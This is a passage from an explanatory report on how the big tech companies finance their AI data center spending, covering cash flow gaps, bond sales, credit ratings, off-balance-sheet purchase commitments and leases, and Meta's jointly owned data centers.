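Nvidia claims much larger gains. It says its GB300 systems do up to 15 times as much agent work per megawatt as the older H200 on one large model, and that Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much as the GB300. These are a seller's best results on chosen models and settings. Li's estimate is lower partly because it covers all the world's chips, including old ones.

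Capital spending is rising partly because of the memory that makes agents run well. Spending on memory doesn't increase the number of operations a data center can perform per second, but it may greatly increase the number of agents the center can run. Only the part of that spending that comes from higher memory prices adds no capacity.

### Power, construction and permits

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, even with these gains. Money alone is not enough to meet this demand, because chips are scarce and are useless without a finished building, a large supply of electricity and permission to operate.

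The money goes first to chips. Demand for them still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview from November 2026. In April, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google was short of computing power in the near term. Microsoft has even helped to finance its suppliers' purchases. Its accounts showed that it was owed $17.8 billion in connection with purchases of server components, up from $8.2 billion nine months earlier. The website om.co interprets this as a way to secure equipment early.

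Electricity is harder to buy quickly. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling need power too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips' draw at over 10 gigawatts (GW) when the world total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which implies more than 20 GW for the data centers that house them. By July 2026, AI computing was drawing tens of GW, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States, so most of the burden falls on American power grids.

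The New Carlisle site has about 1.1 GW of power capacity, or roughly 1 GW for every $32 billion of capital cost. At that ratio, $124.6 billion, the rough lower bound on AI's share of the latest quarter's spending, would require nearly 4 GW of new supply. Newer equipment may have a different ratio, and the companies won't switch on everything they paid for in the same quarter. Still, the scale of the power needed helps explain why Nvidia advertises its chips' output per megawatt. A company with a fixed power supply can produce more only by using that power more efficiently, and it may pay more for a chip that lets it do so. Alphabet (2026) devoted part of a November investor call to its data center energy strategy, with its global head of energy and power among the speakers.

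Construction can also delay new computing capacity. Microsoft added 24 data centers in the September quarter but has strained to bring computing power online and to divide it between its partners and its own AI models, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). Late deliveries by outside builders, like those that led Microsoft to cut its forecast in October, lower capital spending even though the company hasn't decided to spend less. Servers that arrive before the building is ready have to be stored.

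*Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI* (Linford, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Belgian authorities ordered Google to stop work on a nearly finished data center in Farciennes in November 2026 after the site lost its amended permit. People living near a planned site can usually object to it during the permit process. One stopped site is small next to Alphabet's budget and doesn't show how often permits or local opposition delay the companies. But it does show that capital spending can rise without adding computing power, because Alphabet counts a building's cost as it pays the builders, whether or not the data center is allowed to run.

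## How the companies pay for it

The five companies pay for most servers and buildings before these bring in any money. They first use operating cash flow, the money coming in from Google's advertising, Microsoft's software, Amazon's online shops and everything else they already sell. If that isn't enough, they can spend savings from earlier years, pay their shareholders less, borrow or sell new shares.

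Spending savings costs a company only the interest they would have earned. A company can also free up cash by paying shareholders less. A *dividend* is a regular cash payment on each share, and investors usually take a cut as a sign of trouble. In a *buyback*, the company buys its own shares on the stock market, so each remaining share gets a larger part of the profit. Companies usually cut buybacks before dividends because they can do so without breaking a promise. A company can also borrow by selling *bonds*, which are loans that investors can trade. It pays interest, called the coupon, and repays the loan on a fixed date. If it sells new shares instead, it never has to repay the money, but existing owners get a smaller part of the profit.

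### Buybacks went first

*Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) adds up the five companies' cash flows for the first nine months of 2026. The table compares these totals with those for the same months of 2025, in billions of dollars. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages in the article.

| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | about 422 | 542.9 |
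| Capital spending | about 279 | 556.9 |
| Free cash flow | 143.5 | −14.0 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 |
| Left after buybacks and dividends | 27.8 | −64.6 |

In 2025 the companies could pay for their data centers, dividends and large buybacks and still have $27.8 billion left. A year later they were $64.6 billion short, even though they had cut buybacks by 83%. If they had kept buying back shares at the earlier rate, they would have needed about $133 billion from savings and investors. Capital spending exceeded operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011.

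Dividends rose. Even Oracle kept paying its shareholders $0.50 a share each quarter, or about $1.5 billion, while it sold new shares to other investors.

### The gap at each company

Microsoft was the only one of the five companies whose operating cash flow covered its capital spending in its latest quarter. By Ehsan's count, it had $58 billion of operating cash flow and $18.6 billion of free cash flow. Combined with the group's totals, Microsoft's surplus gives a much better estimate of Amazon's deficit than the minimum of $15 billion. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

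| Company | Operating cash flow | Cash capital spending | Surplus or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | +18.6 |
| Meta | about 32 | about 34 | −2.1 |
| Oracle | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | about 43 | about 77 | about −34 |

Amazon's deficit was larger than the whole group's because the other four companies had a combined surplus of about $2 billion. Microsoft's surplus slightly exceeded the deficits of Meta, Oracle and Alphabet. Amazon spent about $1.80 for every dollar its business brought in. Asked about the cost, Jassy told investors that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity if it waited. Fitzgerald quotes him as saying "We can fund this plan."

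Microsoft's surplus may shrink soon. The company expects capital spending, by its own measure, to exceed $50 billion in the December quarter, though $58 billion of operating cash flow could still cover that.

### Alphabet's quarter

Alphabet's operating income, its profit before interest, taxes and investment gains, rose 30% to $40.6 billion in the September quarter, but its operating cash flow fell 13%, from $48.4 billion to $42.3 billion. Cash flow fell because Alphabet had more money tied up in *working capital*, which is unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills, less what the company owes to others. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash, according to Rijo, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

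Before those changes, Alphabet's business generated $59.7 billion, 34% more than a year earlier. That would have paid for the $51.4 billion of capital spending with more than $8 billion to spare.

Two unusual items, the European fine and the growing stock of TPU systems for sale, explain part of the deficit. Inventory used $3.2 billion of cash in the quarter, and the fine would have had to be $5.9 billion to explain the rest. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. The money should come back when customers pay for the chips, but the buildup may continue because a growing chip business will need more stock.

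Higher capital spending reduced free cash flow more than either of these did. Free cash flow went from a surplus of $24.5 billion to a deficit of $9.1 billion in a year, and higher capital spending accounts for $27.4 billion of that fall, about four-fifths.

To cover the $9.1 billion, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and about $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no shares. The $41.1 billion total was four and a half times the gap, which makes sense only given the spending ahead. To reach its forecast range for 2026, Alphabet must spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter, more than $59.7 billion of operating cash flow would cover.

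The new shares followed a much larger share sale, which Alphabet announced in June. That sale raised $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet also had its first quarter of negative free cash flow from April to June, at minus $5.9 billion.

### Oracle's quarter

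Oracle generated $23.1 billion between June and August and spent $28.5 billion, a gap of $5.4 billion. It also sold $20 billion of new shares, which raised $19.9 billion after costs, more than three times the gap. Oracle (2026) describes the sale as an *at-the-market* program, in which a company sells shares gradually on the stock exchange at the day's market price.

Excluding the $11.4 billion that customers paid in advance, Oracle generated only $11.7 billion, and the gap was about three times as wide, at $16.8 billion. The share sale still covers that gap but leaves only about $3 billion, half of which would go on the dividend.

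The advance raises Oracle's operating cash flow this quarter but reduces it in later quarters, because Oracle will receive no new cash when the customer uses the computing power it has already paid for.

Oracle prefers to subtract customers' money from its capital spending, which gives a net cash outlay of $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That figure fairly shows how much of the equipment Oracle had to finance itself, but comparing it with the full $23.1 billion of operating cash flow is misleading. Oracle would seem to have a surplus of about $5 billion, but only because the customers' money is counted twice.

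In June, Oracle said its AI customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion worth of hardware. Contracts with these terms accounted for most of the growth in its order book over the previous six months. When a customer buys the GPUs for use in Oracle's data center, Oracle doesn't have to raise the money for them.

Oracle still needs to raise a lot of money. Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2026. On its September earnings call, chief financial officer Hilary Maxson forecast capital spending of $90–95 billion for the current year, or no more than $70 billion after customers' contributions. If Oracle generates $11.7 billion of cash in each of the remaining three quarters and gets no more advances, it will end the year $32–37 billion short. In July, the rating agency S&P expected a somewhat larger deficit of about $42 billion (Quirke, 2026,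 *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*).

Maxson responded to worries about the deficit by saying that each project brings in plenty of cash once it is running. On that view, Oracle is short of money because it is starting so many projects at once. That may well be true, but Oracle could still depend on investors for as long as it keeps expanding at this rate.

### What is left over twelve months

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62.4 billion of free cash flow over the last four quarters, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald.

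Even the $62.4 billion makes the current position look better than it is. Alphabet accounted for $19.7 billion of that twelve-month total, but in the first nine months of 2026 it spent about $4.8 billion more than it generated. Its free cash flow in the last quarter of 2025 must therefore have been about $24.5 billion, and that quarter drops out of the next twelve-month total. Unless working capital turns sharply in its favor, Alphabet will finish 2026 with negative free cash flow.

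### Bonds that run for decades

In the first ten months of 2026, the five companies sold $182 billion of bonds in the United States, compared with $93.3 billion in all of 2025 and less than $17 billion in 2024, according to *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon sold $37 billion on one day in March and €14.5 billion overseas that week.

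The companies have also borrowed abroad, partly because American investors will lend only so much to the same few companies at good rates. Amazon has borrowed in Canadian dollars and Swiss francs. Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $45 billion of dollar notes and $35.8 billion in other currencies, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026), and the company began selling more euro bonds on November 2.

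Some of these loans run for decades. Alphabet has sold a 100-year bond. Meta, which had no bonds until August 2022, now owes bondholders about $109 billion (Rijo, 2026, *AI's debt bill*). In November 2026 it borrowed €9 billion in six parts, the shortest due in 2031 with a coupon of 4.3% and the longest due in 2065 with a coupon of 6.4%. On the €1.5 billion due in 2065, Meta will pay €96 million a year in interest, or about €3.7 billion by the time it repays the principal.

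Microsoft can borrow on the best terms. On October 29 it sold $25 billion of bonds, its first in dollars since 2017. Investors ordered more than four times that amount, according to *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026), a Swedish report. A company that borrows pays the rate the US government pays for the same length of time, plus an extra charge, or *spread*, for the risk that the company won't repay.

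| Microsoft's bonds | Coupon | Spread | Government's rate, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year, sold in 2017 | 3.30% | 0.85% | 2.45% |
| 5-year, sold in 2026 | 5.20% | 0.45% | 4.75% |
| 10-year, sold in 2026 | 5.55% | 0.65% | 4.90% |
| 30-year, sold in 2026 | 6.25% | 0.95% | 5.30% |

Microsoft pays far more to borrow for ten years than it did in 2017 because the government's own rate has doubled, which raises the cost of every data center built with borrowed money. The spread between Microsoft's rate and the government's has narrowed, so lenders don't think the company has become riskier. If the whole $25 billion cost 5.5%, the interest would come to about $1.4 billion a year, less than 1% of Microsoft's operating cash flow at its latest pace.

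There were small signs that investors were nearing the limit of how much Big Tech debt they wanted. Microsoft's older bonds due in 2057 traded at a spread of 0.74 percentage points that week, up about 0.15 points since the start of October, and the company had to offer a wider spread on its new 30-year bonds. For the longest bonds in the sale, due in 2066, the banks first suggested a spread of up to 1.35 points. That matched comparable bonds from Alphabet and Amazon, which have lower credit ratings, as InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026) notes, citing Bloomberg.

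Meta pays more than Microsoft to borrow. About a week after Microsoft's debt sale, Meta sold $15 billion of dollar notes maturing as late as 2056, with coupons of up to 7.5%. If the longest notes carry the highest coupon, the gap between the two companies on 30-year debt is 1.25 percentage points.

### Who lenders trust

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. S&P's scale starts at AAA and runs down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for the steps between. Anything below BBB− is *junk*, which many pension funds and insurers can't or won't hold. In Quirke's July comparison, Microsoft had AAA, Alphabet AA+ and Amazon AA. Oracle had BBB−, seven steps below Amazon and one above junk.

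S&P had cut Oracle to that level on July 9. It said it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest, and it worried that about half of Oracle's order book depended on one customer, OpenAI. The other two big agencies rate Oracle one step higher. On November 2, Moody's confirmed its Baa2 rating, the equivalent of BBB, but with a negative outlook, which means it may cut the rating later (东方财富网, *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望*, 2026). Fitch confirmed its BBB rating the same day, with a stable outlook. It judged that Oracle had ample financial flexibility, including more than $37 billion of cash and securities (东方财富网, *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级*, 2026).

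Investors are less sure. They can insure a bond against default with a contract called a *credit default swap*. At the end of October, insuring $10 million of Meta's debt cost $116,000 a year, and insuring the same amount of Oracle's cost about $275,000. By November 12 the price for Oracle was about $300,000, up from less than $60,000 a year earlier, according to Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*. A rough formula turns such a price into a probability:

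chance of default in a year ≈ yearly cost of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

If lenders lose 60% of their money when a company defaults, a common assumption, Oracle's chance of default is about 5% a year (3% ÷ 60%) and Meta's is about 2%. Both estimates are probably too high, because sellers of default insurance also charge for bearing the risk. But that charge does not easily explain the gap between the two companies or the fivefold rise for Oracle.

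### Slower growth in advertising and retail

Alphabet borrows cheaply because lenders expect advertising to keep bringing in cash. Revenue from Google Search grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected. Google's wider advertising and consumer business grew 11% that quarter, to $96.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

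*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the quarter, slower than the 11% for the year to date, and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together these account for the 12% growth in Search revenue. David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told clients that investors fear AI is taking business away from search. Pichai, however, said AI was making the number of searches grow faster than at any time in five years. Both could be right if people search more but click on fewer ads per search.

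Alphabet's advertising and consumer business is growing 12% a year, which is healthy for its size, but the company's capital spending grew 114%. The business earned $39.2 billion of operating income in the quarter, $12.2 billion less than Alphabet spent on property and equipment. Google Cloud doubled its revenue, but it still earns less than a third as much profit as that business does.

The slowdown is not general. Meta, which also depends on advertising, increased its revenue by 26%, though its operating profit fell. Amazon, which has the largest funding gap, is more exposed than either because its retail business leaves it little cash to spare. It has the thinnest margins, with operating cash flow of about 21 cents for each dollar of revenue, compared with 33 cents at Alphabet and 63 cents at Microsoft. Its third-quarter results disappointed investors, and it gave a cautious outlook.

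### Ordinary finance or a warning sign

Companies have long borrowed to build things that will earn money for years, and railways and power companies did so heavily. On that view, the last two decades were unusual, because technology companies were so profitable that they hardly needed to borrow. Hood said that Microsoft would borrow more when market conditions were favorable, which suggests that it has a choice. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, called Alphabet's trouble "a 'how do we pay for it' problem", since customers clearly wanted what it was building. Many shareholders don't seem to mind. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, said that investors care far more about earnings per share than about free cash flow.

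Most of those who see a warning sign start with Oracle. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, would give a company time to prove its business but argues that S&P's forecasts don't fit its rating. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reported that bond investors were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk. Dubitsky would cut the rating by six steps. He calculates that Oracle's debts and similar obligations are 9.3 times its earnings, and he considers three times right for an investment-grade company. He has predicted Oracle's fall into junk since December 2025, and S&P's downgrade brought its rating closer to his. But his ratio depends on how much of Oracle's future rent and purchases one counts as debt today, and Moody's and Fitch both rate Oracle far higher than he does.

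If Meta stopped building, it could repay its $109 billion of bonds with about ten months of operating cash flow. Oracle owes about $135 billion, which would take roughly four years to repay at its last financial year's rate of operating cash flow, or three at its latest quarterly rate, excluding the customers' advance. Both would take longer if the calculation included everything they have signed for but not yet paid.

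Strong demand for the companies' bonds is weaker evidence that the spending will pay off than it seems. Investors ordered nearly six times as many of Meta's euro bonds as it had to sell, but they were betting only that Meta would repay them, which it can do from advertising even if its data centers never earn anything. Shareholders bear the risk that the data centers fail, as well as the cost of the $37.5 billion of new shares that Meta has sold and the $60 billion more it has prepared to sell. Alphabet, for one, expects a server to last six years, so a bond due in 2065 will still need repaying long after the servers it bought are gone. The long maturity doesn't make the servers a good investment, though it does protect Meta from having to borrow again at a bad time.

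The warning is justified for Oracle, because its lenders have far less of that second source of money to rely on. They depend on the data centers and the customers who have promised to use them. For Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, borrowing still looks like ordinary finance, with shareholders bearing most of the risk. Amazon probably belongs with them, though a few more quarters with a $34 billion gap would make that less certain.

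## Commitments that the total leaves out

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the September quarter of 2026. By the end of that quarter, it had also agreed to $924.4 billion of future purchases, eighteen times as much. The $230.4 billion total excludes these purchases because Alphabet hasn't paid for them yet. Alphabet also doesn't record them as a debt on its *balance sheet*, the list of what a company owns and owes on a given day, because it will owe the money only if its suppliers deliver.

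The other companies have signed similar contracts, and some have guaranteed other firms' bills. Payments under these commitments fall due at different times, and much of the money will never count as capital spending.

| Obligation | When the company pays | Cash capital spending? |
|---|---|---|
| Order for servers or network equipment for its own use | Around delivery | Yes |
| Contract for electricity | As the power arrives, often with a minimum payment | No |
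| Lease that has not begun | Over the life of the lease, once the building is ready | No |
| Computing power rented from another company | As the service runs | No |
| Share in a jointly owned data center company | As construction proceeds | Unclear |
| Guarantee of another company's bills | Only if that company fails to pay | No |

Any forecast of next year's capital spending already includes servers on order, so adding purchase commitments to the forecast would count those servers twice.

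A contract can also tie up cash early. By March 2026 Meta had set aside $5 billion under one multi-year purchase agreement, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). Meta can't use that money for anything else until it has met its side of the contract.

### Alphabet's trillion dollars

Contracts with more than a year to run make up $802.1 billion of Alphabet's purchase commitments, according to *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a blog post based on the companies' quarterly filings. These contracts reserve suppliers' production capacity for the technical infrastructure Alphabet will use and for parts of the hardware it will sell, and they also cover electricity and content licenses. The other $122.3 billion is mostly purchase orders that suppliers haven't yet filled.

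Alphabet has $213.4 billion to pay within twelve months, slightly more than the $195–205 billion of capital spending it forecasts for all of 2026. It expects to make the large majority of its supply payments by the end of 2031, although some energy contracts run to 2054. If it paid the remaining $711 billion by the end of 2031, the payments would average about $167 billion a year. The true average will be lower, partly because some energy payments fall after 2031 and partly because Alphabet counts the maximum wherever a price or quantity can vary.

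Most of Alphabet's electricity contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of power, used or not, and to pay a substantial fee if it ends the contract early. Its purchase orders may be easier to cancel. Amazon leaves most of its own purchase orders out of its count of commitments because it can generally cancel them. If Alphabet can cancel its orders too, and if all $122.3 billion of them fall due within a year, only about $91 billion of the $213.4 billion is firm.

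Alphabet also reported $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations" on its October earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes. Leases, mostly for data centers and energy, make up $130.5 billion of this. They begin between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Together with the purchases, these obligations bring Alphabet's commitments to $1.08 trillion.

*Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) puts Alphabet's purchase commitments at $811 billion at the end of June, which is 14% more than three months earlier.

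### How the other companies count

The table gives the latest figures for four companies in billions of dollars. All are for the end of September 2026 except Microsoft's leases, which are for the end of June and come from the financial news service 9fin.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 |
| Meta | 454.5 | 355.7 |
| Amazon | 254.4 | 164.9 |
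| Microsoft | no total in its quarterly report | 329.1 |

Sean warns against adding up the purchase commitments, because each company counts them differently. Where a price or quantity can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count the least. Alphabet's lead is therefore probably smaller than it looks. Microsoft gives no total, but it warns investors that it may have to sign long-term commitments to get scarce supplies.

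Meta counts only contracts that it can't cancel. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of them are for AI infrastructure. About $46 billion falls due in the last quarter of 2026, $121 billion in 2027 and $287 billion later. The total has nearly doubled in six months, from $237.7 billion in March, when only $47.7 billion was due in 2027.

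Amazon's $254.4 billion consists of $159.6 billion for property and equipment and $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software. Only $14 billion of the property and equipment falls due in the December quarter, although Amazon spent about $77 billion in the quarter before. Amazon must therefore buy much of its equipment on orders it can still cancel, or sign contracts shortly before delivery. Some of its payments are also for equipment already delivered. For 2027 it has firm contracts for $63.9 billion, less than a third of the $220 billion it plans to spend in 2026. Contractually, Amazon has much more room to cut spending than Alphabet or Meta, but if it canceled orders it might lose its place in the queue for scarce chips.

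### Leases on unfinished buildings

A company often signs a lease years before the data center is ready. It pays no rent and records no obligation on its balance sheet until the lease begins. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Moody's had counted $662 billion of such leases at the five companies. By August, the investment bank Morgan Stanley put the figure at $1.1 trillion.

Microsoft's share rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one financial year. Meta's rose from $182.9 billion in March to $279 billion in June and $355.7 billion in September. In July, Meta signed about $68 billion of leases that begin in 2027 and 2028 and run for 18 to 20 years, according to BTW Media.

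These totals look less alarming as yearly payments. If Meta spread its $355.7 billion evenly over 20 years, the rent would be about $18 billion a year, or a seventh of its operating cash flow at the latest quarterly rate. The 20-year term is a guess, since Meta's leases run from just over one year to 30 years. But a company that cuts its capital spending, which it can do within a few quarters, would still owe rent on a lease signed in 2026, possibly until the late 2040s.

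Subtracting the other companies' figures from Morgan Stanley's $1.1 trillion gives a rough estimate of Oracle's share. Without Meta's and Microsoft's June figures, $492 billion is left for Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. Alphabet and Amazon had $295 billion between them in September, which leaves about $200 billion for Oracle, though rounding alone could move that by $50 billion either way. Even $150 billion would be nearly two years of Oracle's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, which is more relative to revenue than at any of the other four companies.

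### Capacity rented from neoclouds

Hyperscalers also rent computers from other companies. Some of these are *neoclouds*, younger companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips. Neoclouds have no large advertising or software business to pay for their chips, so they need outside money, which a contract with a hyperscaler helps them raise.

Suppose a hyperscaler agrees to pay a neocloud $2 billion a year for five years. The neocloud borrows $6 billion against the contract to buy chips. Once the chips are running, it uses the rent to pay for electricity and staff and to repay the loan. The $6 billion counts as the neocloud's capital spending, while the hyperscaler pays $2 billion a year out of operating cash flow. If the hyperscaler leaves after five years, the neocloud must find a new customer for its old chips.

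Suppliers and data center developers can borrow against a hyperscaler's leases, guarantees or purchase commitments, according to Morgan Stanley researchers cited in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*. These companies can then build before the hyperscaler has paid anything or recorded a debt.

Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of computing power over five years from one cloud company. Its obligation falls by the value of any of that capacity the company sells to other customers. The arrangement costs Meta little while computing power is scarce, but if the company can't find other customers in a slump, Meta may have to pay for all of it.

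Alphabet has made similar promises on a larger scale, with $98.5 billion of guarantees and backstops for other companies' data centers and power equipment, according to Rijo. In some of these, Alphabet promises to pay for a data center if the tenant doesn't. At the end of 2025, its backstops came to at most $5.7 billion and helped suppliers buy equipment for future power projects, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its annual report. Most of the $98.5 billion must be in addition to Alphabet's $1.08 trillion, because only $21.5 billion of the $1.08 trillion is for something other than purchases or leases.

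More outside money may follow. In August 2026 Nvidia signed memoranda with six financial firms, including BlackRock, KKR and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500 billion for data centers and GPUs, according to SentiSense's *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*. Such memoranda usually don't bind anyone to pay. If the firms raise the money, outside investors will own more of the chips as well as the buildings, and less of the spending on AI will show up in the five companies' capital spending.

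### Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas

Meta will occupy two large data center campuses without owning most of either. Its partners are funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital for Hyperion, in Louisiana (Meta, 2025), and BlackRock for a campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). For each campus, Meta and its partners set up a separate company that builds and owns the data center.

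| | Louisiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Owner of 80% | Blue Owl's funds | BlackRock's funds |
| Meta's 20% of the cost | $5.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Meta's leases begin | 2029 | 2028 |
| First term of the leases | 4 years | 4 years |
| Meta guarantees the value for | 16 years | 16 years |

In El Paso, Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock's funds contributed about $4.9 billion in cash. The new company then paid Meta about $1 billion, which left Meta with $1.3 billion in the project, close to its 20% share. The partners pay the remaining costs in the same proportions. BlackRock's side draws on $12.5 billion of debt, which is more than its $11.2 billion share of the cost, so some of the debt probably covers interest and other expenses during construction.

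Meta's share of the $41 billion for both sites is $8.2 billion. Fitzgerald says he doesn't know whether that share will appear in the company's capital spending. The $41 billion covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers. If Meta buys the servers itself, they will count as capital spending.

Meta will pay rent once the buildings are ready. The Louisiana leases are operating leases, so that rent will come out of operating cash flow. The four-year term is short, since leases for data centers this large typically run for at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. Meta can leave early if it needs less computing power than expected. In El Paso, it can also extend the leases four times, for a total of up to 20 years.

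Lenders would normally be wary of a large building whose only tenant can leave after four years. To reassure them, Meta guarantees part of the building's value. In El Paso the guaranteed value starts at about $13 billion and falls over time. If Meta leaves in the first 16 years and certain conditions are met, the most it has to pay is:

guaranteed value at the time − market value of the buildings

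Suppose Meta leaves after eight years, when the guaranteed value has fallen to $9 billion. It pays up to $4 billion if the buildings are then worth $5 billion, and nothing if they are worth $10 billion. The Louisiana guarantee works similarly, with a cap on the payment.

During those 16 years, Meta bears most of the loss if it leaves and the buildings are worth little. The owners bear any loss the guarantee doesn't cover, and Meta, as part owner, takes a fifth of it. After 16 years the guarantee ends, and the outside investors carry much more of the risk. Lenders are fairly safe at first, because the $13 billion guarantee in El Paso is larger than the $12.5 billion of debt. In Louisiana, the guarantee led lenders to compete to provide $26 billion of debt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). The lenders are relying largely on Meta,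 even though the debt stays off its books.

### Morgan Stanley's $3 trillion

In August 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that the five hyperscalers and the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom had roughly $3 trillion of commitments that weren't on their balance sheets. Axios reports that the main parts were $1.1 trillion of hyperscaler leases that hadn't yet begun and $1.7 trillion of purchase commitments by all seven companies. The companies also had about $770 billion of debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets.

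Alphabet accounts for much of the recent increase. Morgan Stanley puts Alphabet's purchase commitments at $707 billion, up from $72.5 billion for 2025. The $707 billion is $104 billion less than Chang's figure for the same date, probably because Morgan Stanley left out short-term purchase orders.

The $3 trillion may count some purchases twice, because it includes commitments by both chip companies and their customers. If Alphabet orders $10 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, and Broadcom orders $4 billion of parts to make them, the two companies' commitments add up to $14 billion, but Alphabet's $10 billion already pays for the parts. The same could happen when one hyperscaler rents computing power from another that has ordered the chips to provide it.

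Double counting between chip companies and their customers probably adds little to the Wall Street Journal's count of over $3 trillion at nine companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone had $2.4 trillion of that, according to the research site MacroMicro, so leaving out the chip companies would remove about a fifth of the total at most. Commitments signed since that count could easily exceed that amount, given that Alphabet alone added $113 billion of purchase commitments between June and September.

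Payments on the $3 trillion are spread over decades, and companies may renegotiate some of the contracts, as Axios notes.

### Hidden leverage

Critics say that the five companies have far more *leverage* than their balance sheets suggest. Leverage is the use of borrowed money, which makes gains and losses larger for the owners. Chris Bryant, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, counts over $2.5 trillion of commitments and concludes that the companies' freedom to cut spending is largely an illusion, according to Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *The "Source" of Massive Capital Expenditures* (2026) warns that the commitments could leave the companies short of cash if data centers earn less than they expect. The rating agency KBRA says in *AI Credit* that the commitments are increasingly important in judging whether the companies can repay their debts.

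Most of these numbers come from the companies' own filings, so "hidden" is too strong a word. Alphabet's $924.4 billion and Meta's $355.7 billion are both in the notes. But the different rules make the companies hard to compare, and Microsoft's quarterly report gives no purchase total. It is harder still to find out how much suppliers, developers and neoclouds have borrowed on the basis of a hyperscaler's promises.

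A purchase commitment also differs from a loan because a company that orders chips pays only if they arrive, and can then use them or perhaps sell them. A borrower has already received the money and must repay it whatever happens. Computing power is still scarce, according to Tirupattur's *Thoughts on the Market* (2026), a Morgan Stanley podcast, so companies could probably find buyers for their chips for now. In a slump, though, several companies might try to sell at once, just as their guarantees came due.

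Customer contracts cover part of the commitments. Alphabet has a *backlog* of $567.7 billion, the value of signed customer contracts that it has yet to deliver and record as revenue. That is about 53% of its $1.08 trillion of commitments, but the same revenue must also pay for staff, existing data centers and the other costs of serving those customers. One contract in the backlog, worth $16.8 billion, is with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

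Meta has much less of this protection. It has committed to about $810 billion of purchases and leases, which is more than six years of operating cash flow at the latest quarterly rate. Because it builds mainly for its own services, it has to pay most of that from advertising, whether or not its AI products make money.

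## How the spending reaches profits

Amazon reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the September quarter of 2026, the highest in its history. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was negative $42.4 billion, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Margins can rise while free cash flow falls because a server's price reduces free cash flow when Amazon pays it, but reduces profit only gradually.

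The record was for operating income. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% because the year-earlier quarter included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic.

### Cost divided by years

The part of an asset's cost that a company charges against each year's profit is *depreciation*. The number of years over which it spreads the cost is the asset's *useful life*, which the company estimates itself. Hyperscalers use the straight-line method, which charges the same amount every year:

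yearly depreciation = cost ÷ useful life in years

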